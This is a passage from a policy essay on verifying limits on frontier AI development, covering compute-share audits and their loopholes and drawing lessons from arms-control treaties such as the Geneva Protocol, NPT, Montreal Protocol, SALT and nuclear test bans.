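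Random sampling helps to some extent. If a tenth of the compute in the exempt category really went to capability research, 30 samples would include at least one such project 96 percent of the time. If a fiftieth did, any one report would have a 45 percent chance of including one, and a year of fortnightly reports would almost certainly include one. These odds hold only if readers can recognise a mislabelled project from its own company's description. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks limits on inputs such as compute are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but calls them "fairly easy to game". Leicht would combine them, in sequence, with safety standards and limits on how fast capabilities may rise.

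A purpose-based limit is meant to allow internal work that isn't aimed at building better AI. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents did mathematics, so their run would probably fall outside the capability category, unless OpenAI later trained a model on the transcripts. Because the limit allows such work, it does little about the misuse of existing models, which other rules would have to address.

### Research that customers do

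Letting companies serve customers freely creates a loophole, because some customers, such as Cursor, build AI. If a tenth of the customer compute in Larsen and Dean's reallocated accounts went to outside AI research, that research would use about 5 percent of the company's total compute, equal to a quarter of the 20 percent the company devotes to capabilities. A developer could encourage this by giving a friendly start-up cheap access and later buying the start-up or its results.

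Larsen and Dean count research on outside compute among the attacks that worry them most, partly because it can grow without anyone intending to deceive. They recommend that companies explicitly state in their reports that they aren't doing it. Such a statement creates liability, but an auditor at one company can't see what its staff buy from another, so auditors would have to compare records across companies to check it. Applying a delay to released models as well as internal ones would partly close this gap, since outside researchers couldn't use a newer model either.

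Customers who don't allow the company to keep their data make this harder. For these customers, Larsen and Dean's log would contain the account, the model and the token count, but no transcript. The auditor could see that an account used a billion tokens, but not whether it used them to write contracts or to design a training method. A company might also disguise its own research as a customer's confidential traffic. Auditors could guard against that by checking that large confidential accounts belong to real customers who pay normal prices, but that check wouldn't detect a real customer doing AI research.

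### Trade secrets and access

Inspectors who can read a company's code can also pass it to competitors. AI Frontiers argues that inspection might not add much to existing leaks, because states can already steal most of the code. Employees move between companies and discuss breakthroughs on internal message boards, intelligence services can bribe or coerce them, and hackers can get in through network software or the hardware supply chain.

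That reply underestimates how much more an inspector could learn than a spy. A spy gets fragments and has to work out which ones matter, while an inspector could ask the engineer who wrote the code. The loss would also fall mostly on the country that was ahead. Lifland and colleagues say one advantage of a purely American slowdown is that Chinese companies would have worse models and algorithms to steal. Letting in inspectors from both countries would give up some of that advantage. Publishing only the shares of compute would reveal much less, so it is easier to ask for, although the auditor who checks the figures would still need to see the work behind them.

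A reader of the August post pointed out that the only demonstrated case of employee-level access, METR's at Anthropic, is voluntary, so a company could withdraw it once an audit threatened its training plans. Another reader contrasted this with banking, where examiners have a legal right to arrive unannounced. One critic disputed the proposal's claim that the US government could require pacing today, replying that no existing statute covers compute allocation. The critic estimated that an enforceable rule under a new law would take four to six years. Others answered that Congress has passed emergency laws within days.

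### From one government to two rivals

Larsen and Dean's method depends on a government that can punish false reports. No court could do that between rival states. A Chinese company files nothing with California, and Beijing would have little reason to rely on an American auditor. AI Frontiers proposes joint inspectors, and would look for hidden projects by comparing chip makers' production and sales records with the compute that each country declares. This check matters more for a limit set as a share than for most limits, because nobody can calculate 15 percent without knowing the total.

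The United States could also start alone. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) argues that this is feasible because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Suppose China has a million chips and uses 66 percent of them for capability research, while American companies have nine million and limit such research to 15 percent. American research would still have 1.35 million chips against China's 660,000. With the sixfold lead that Rhodium Group projects for 2027, it would have 900,000. But under the August minimums, which leave 5 percent for research, it would have only 450,000 chips even with a ninefold lead, fewer than China.

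Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and the United States couldn't. If four American companies of equal size shared the 1.35 million chips, each would have about 340,000, about half as many as a single Chinese project with 660,000. The four companies would also duplicate many of each other's experiments.

The American lead makes a unilateral slowdown feasible, but it would also make an equal percentage limit unattractive to China. If both countries held research to 15 percent of their compute, American companies would keep nine times as many research chips as Chinese companies for as long as the agreement lasted. Chinese negotiators would probably ask for equal numbers of chips instead. If China used 150,000 chips for research, matching that number would limit American companies to less than 2 percent of their compute for research, a far deeper cut than any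 of the American proposals short of a full pause.

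## What does arms control show about limiting production but not use?

A treaty that capped training and left inference unrestricted would limit how developers make AI models but not how people use them. Governments have made similar distinctions for a century, in treaties on poison gas, nuclear material and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Under treaties on warships and missiles, rivals who accepted a limit on one weapon often moved their money into another.

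### Poison gas

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but let states develop, make and stockpile them, the reverse of what a training limit would do. As Zanders recounts in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025), diplomats at the League of Nations knew that many war gases also had commercial uses. René Viviani, a French delegate, argued in 1920 that nobody could prevent the use of poison gas without preventing its manufacture, and that this would be even harder than preventing the manufacture of guns and ammunition.

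The *1925 Geneva Protocol Text* (1925) bound its parties only toward one another. Many reserved the right to retaliate in kind, which gave them a reason to keep stocks. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, although both had joined. Zanders still credits the protocol with upholding a norm that later treaties could build on.

A ban on use suits poison gas better than it would suit AI. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) notes that the Geneva Protocol covered only the most observable use of gas, on the battlefield. Gas attacks leave victims and witnesses, but if someone uses a model to design a virus, nobody else may know until the virus spreads.

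The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 banned the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Industry still needed toxic chemicals, so the convention counts them as weapons unless their owner intends them for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities fit that purpose (text published by the OPCW, which enforces the convention). A water company can own tonnes of chlorine, but it would have to explain a stock a hundred times larger than it could use.

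Inspectors can measure quantities but not intent. Under an AI treaty, they could similarly compare a company's chips with the customers it says it serves. This would work less well than it does for chlorine, because a dangerous project might need only a small share of a company's chips, as the Navier–Stokes run probably did.

### Nuclear material

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons may enrich uranium and separate plutonium, even though either can fuel a bomb. In return, they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that none of it goes into weapons. For each plant, inspectors calculate:

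unaccounted material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Nuclear inspectors investigate a discrepancy in a plant's plutonium accounts if it is larger than measurement error can explain. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. A plant that separates 8 tonnes a year and measures it to within 1 percent could show a discrepancy of 80 kilograms, or ten bombs' worth, without any cheating. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras, seals and frequent visits. Checks on data centres' accounts would have the same weakness, since some computing capacity would always be unexplained.

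Governments have also discussed a treaty to end the production of fissile material (enriched uranium or plutonium) for weapons. The UN General Assembly called for one in 1993, but countries have never agreed on a text. Most versions would not cover existing stocks, and Pakistan has blocked negotiations, saying a treaty would lock in India's larger stock.

Most draft AI agreements would have the same effect, because they restrict new training and leave existing models in use. Countries without a strong model could object as Pakistan does, but they would be easier to compensate. India can't share its plutonium without losing it, but an American company could give another country access to a model and still have it. Plan A relies on this by requiring leading companies to give others access.

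### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful example of limiting production while leaving most use free. It restricts each country's production and consumption of chemicals that destroy ozone, and it defines consumption by a sum that officials can do from factory and customs records:

consumption = production + imports − exports

The Montreal Protocol limited the production of chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, but it didn't require anyone to inspect refrigerators, and people could keep the ones they owned. The parties exempted some essential uses, such as asthma inhalers, and didn't count chemicals that factories used up as raw material for other products. Countries have since phased out about 99 percent of the substances the treaty controls.

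This approach worked partly because refrigerators leak and wear out, so ending production gradually ended most use as well. Scientists could also check compliance from outside by sampling the air. In 2018, they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had risen again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. AI models, by contrast, don't wear out, and training them leaves no trace in the atmosphere.

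Manufacturers replaced many of the chemicals banned under the Montreal Protocol with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. In 2016, the parties agreed to limit those too. The substitutes had at least met the treaty's original aim. But if a limit on pretraining led AI developers to use reinforcement learning instead, they could still produce the dangerous abilities that the limit was meant to prevent.

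### Cruisers, warheads and underground tests

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers that each major naval power could own. It limited other warships only individually, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, so navies could build as many as they could afford. They competed to build cruisers at the limit, much as Nvidia later designed the H20 to fit under US chip export limits. A 1927 conference failed to stop this competition, and Britain, Japan and the United States did not cap their cruiser fleets until 1930.

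The treaty was still useful. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) concludes that the naval limits reduced spending on large warships for over a decade, even though other arming continued. Cruisers were poor substitutes for battleships, since a cruiser's 8-inch shell weighed roughly an eighth as much as a battleship's 16-inch one. A pretraining cap would similarly do more good if reinforcement learning and longer reasoning turned out to be poor substitutes for pretraining.

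SALT I, a US-Soviet agreement of 1972, had a larger gap. It froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads on each missile. The United States had already begun to deploy Minuteman III, which carried three warheads. By the mid-1970s, it had 550 of them, with 1,650 warheads in silos that had held 550. The Soviet Union followed with missiles that could carry up to ten warheads each.

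A pretraining cap would resemble a limit on launchers, and post-training, scaffolds and longer reasoning would resemble extra warheads on each launcher. In both cases, negotiators could see before signing that the limit left these additions out. Many strategists thought that multiple warheads made a crisis more dangerous, because one attacking warhead could destroy several on the ground. A pretraining cap could do similar harm if it pushed developers toward the self-training loop that Ord worries about.

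The START treaty of 1991 counted warheads by assigning a number to each type of missile, and inspectors checked that missiles carried no more than that. An AI treaty could likewise treat each model as if its owner had already applied the best known post-training, although nobody knows how much better next year's methods will be.

Negotiators also tend to leave out whatever is hardest to check. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The treaty signed that year didn't cover underground tests, and the two countries later conducted most of their nuclear tests underground. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but didn't stop the development of new warheads. A pretraining-only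 limit could have similar partial success, for example by stopping the largest training runs without stopping AI progress.

### When rivals can agree on a limit

Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 military technologies to explain why states manage to limit some and not others. They ask how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armies and the economy use each technology. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

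| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Missiles in silos: few technical obstacles to agreement | Warships and tanks: agreements that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| **They look alike** | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons and recent drones: no agreements |

Technologies can move between these groups. In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze partly because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles shared boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, military missiles were in hardened silos, and the United States no longer demanded inspections. Satellites moved the other way, since a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed repeatedly.

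Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right group a "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it. They suggest that states limit what others do with AI instead of what they possess, but acknowledge that states could then respond only after the damage was done.

Coe and Vaynman describe the conflict between inspection and secrecy with a formal model. Let τ be the probability that monitoring catches a cheat in a given period. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring satisfies:

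τ_min ≤ τ ≤ τ_max

τ_min is the lowest level of inspection that deters cheating, and τ_max is the highest level at which the inspecting state would still rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned. τ_min is higher when cheating succeeds quickly or brings a large advantage, and τ_max is lower when there are secrets near the inspected activity. If τ_min is higher than τ_max, no agreement will hold, even if both states would gain from one.

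Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein resisted inspections after the 1991 Gulf War largely because they could have revealed how to overthrow him. By contrast, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles succeeded after American negotiators stopped asking to inspect any site at any time. They instead proposed access to one production plant and the use of a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of other missiles.

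### Pretraining, post-training and inference

Under the theory, large pretraining runs have the best chance of a workable limit. A cap on FLOP applies to military and civilian runs alike, so inspectors have to establish a run's size and not its purpose. Otherwise, pretraining would seem to fall in the dead zone, because data centres that train models look much like those that serve customers. Vaynman and Volpe also left the means of production out of their study, and chips and training fit that category better than they fit the category of weapons. This is only partly encouraging, because they say most of the technologies they left out look alike in military and civilian use and no state has agreed to limit them.

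The short time available for detection is a bigger problem. If a battleship took three years to build, a 6 percent chance of noticing the work in any given month gave about a 90 percent chance of noticing it before the ship was finished. A thousand H100s could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about a month, so inspectors would need a 90 percent chance of catching it in that one month to do as well. A treaty that catches a run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning", as Daley puts it. A higher cap would make τ_min much easier to reach, because a prohibited run would take longer or need far more chips.

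The difficulty with τ_max is that the same chips may serve companies, intelligence agencies and armed forces. Daley warns that even summary records could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its compute, and expects a cycle in which a country that fears spying restricts access, its rival becomes suspicious and demands more access, and the demand increases the first country's fear.

Software might break this cycle by checking private records and releasing only the result. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) cites a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected shared code and ran it on data they kept secret from one another. It used existing hardware features, and Harack doubts these could withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

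Coe and Vaynman use nuclear weapons to explain why some stages of weapon-making are easier to limit than others. Plants that make fissile material are large, few and slow. Turning that material into a bomb is quick, needs little space and could happen at many military bases, so inspectors would have to search far more secret places. A small post-training run could likewise happen almost anywhere, and a hospital that adapts a model uses the same methods as someone who adapts it for harm. But very large post-training runs, like those behind Grok 4 and Composer 2.5, need as much hardware as pretraining and would be about as easy to find. The size of a run therefore seems to matter more to inspectors than whether it is pretraining or post-training.

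For inference, the answer depends on what the limit is for. A cap on a country's total inference could tolerate some error. Coe and Vaynman make a similar point about nuclear weapons, where a limit of a hundred needs less monitoring than a complete ban because a few hidden weapons would matter less. A ban on using models for a particular purpose falls into the dead zone, since inspectors would have to read prompts to enforce it. Vaynman and Volpe's alternative, limiting actions with visible effects, could cover cyberattacks on hospitals, but it would protect poorly against superintelligence because there might be no chance to respond afterwards.

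### Where training stops resembling production

Training resembles production because it comes first, needs large facilities and yields a product that people then use. But a treaty that limits the production of a weapon or a chemical can usually rely on each unit being in only one place, whereas a model is easy to copy. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can send a trillion-weight model, stored at one byte per weight, in 13 minutes. Inspectors who can watch a country destroy missiles or nerve gas can't confirm that it has deleted every copy of a model, so a single successful violation might be impossible to undo.

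People can also run a finished model any number of times, whereas an army that fires its shells has to make more, so a limit on producing shells eventually limits their use. Running a model takes chips each time, so chips play a role closer to that of nuclear material. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a treaty on that basis, under which only countries with certified AI regulation could import advanced chips. Each item covered by nuclear export rules has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while one to three companies control many steps in the AI supply chain. A limit on chips would restrict inference as well as training, because most AI chips can do both.

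Production and use are also hard to separate because inference can produce training data. Similarly, a reactor that burns uranium to generate electricity also creates plutonium, so the IAEA tracks spent fuel as well as inspecting enrichment plants. But spent fuel is heavy, radioactive and useless for weapons until a special plant separates out the plutonium, whereas anyone can copy a model's answers and train on them wherever there are enough chips.

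### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution paper, Koonin (2026) argues that the analogy with nuclear arms control fails. Koonin notes that nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants, rare materials and seismic signals, whereas anyone can copy model weights in seconds and run them without leaving an observable signature. Koonin adds that training a 70-billion-weight model on rented chips is indistinguishable from running a weather forecast. That may be true from outside the building, but an inspector could still tell them apart by examining the cloud provider's records, the traffic between chips and the computation itself. The argument is also weaker for the largest training runs, which need tens of thousands of chips for months.

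Koonin also disagrees with most treaty drafts, which assume that development is easier to control than use. He thinks governments can regulate the use of AI within their borders, and already do, but can't prevent its development worldwide. The disagreement is partly about whether the controls are domestic or international. A government can punish a bank for using a biased model to decide on loans, but it can't easily check how another country's companies use theirs.

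NIPP, an American defence policy institute, objects that AI is a general-purpose capability that countries compete over through inputs such as chips, not a class of weapons that states can count and cap. This is a good objection to counting models, but it doesn't rule out counting the inputs. NIPP also argues that China would gain from slowing everyone else down while it tries to catch up, which is a reason for American officials to reject a limit even if inspectors could verify it.

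Other experts accept the comparison, at least in part. Koonin notes that the historian Niall Ferguson, in another Hoover paper, draws on nuclear history to argue for AI arms control between the United States and China. Belfield finds the comparison appealing because frontier training is expensive and visible, but says it would weaken if algorithms improved greatly or developers could spread training across many sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying AI development would be no harder than the nuclear verification states have already achieved. The conclusion concerns development that relies on thousands of specialised chips, so it applies more to large training runs than to small-scale post-training or inference.

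In their November study for the Safe AI Forum, Shih and colleagues use past cooperation to explore what the United States and China could and could not verify about AI. They examine how to turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims and how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust. They say more ambitious arrangements may become necessary as AI improves, and they hope to help both countries prepare.

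The Joint Verification Experiment is a Cold War precedent for building such tools together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), which shares two authors with the Safe AI Forum study, cites it. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, which helped settle a dispute over how to estimate their size. Two years later, the countries ratified their 1974 treaty limiting underground tests. In an AI version, American and Chinese engineers could test their tools on the same harmless training run to see whether the tools can distinguish it from inference.

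Daley notes that an international group of scientists spent two decades testing ideas that later went into the verification system for the 1996 nuclear test ban. He recommends short rounds of joint AI tests, starting with national or unofficial exercises, because two decades would be far too slow.
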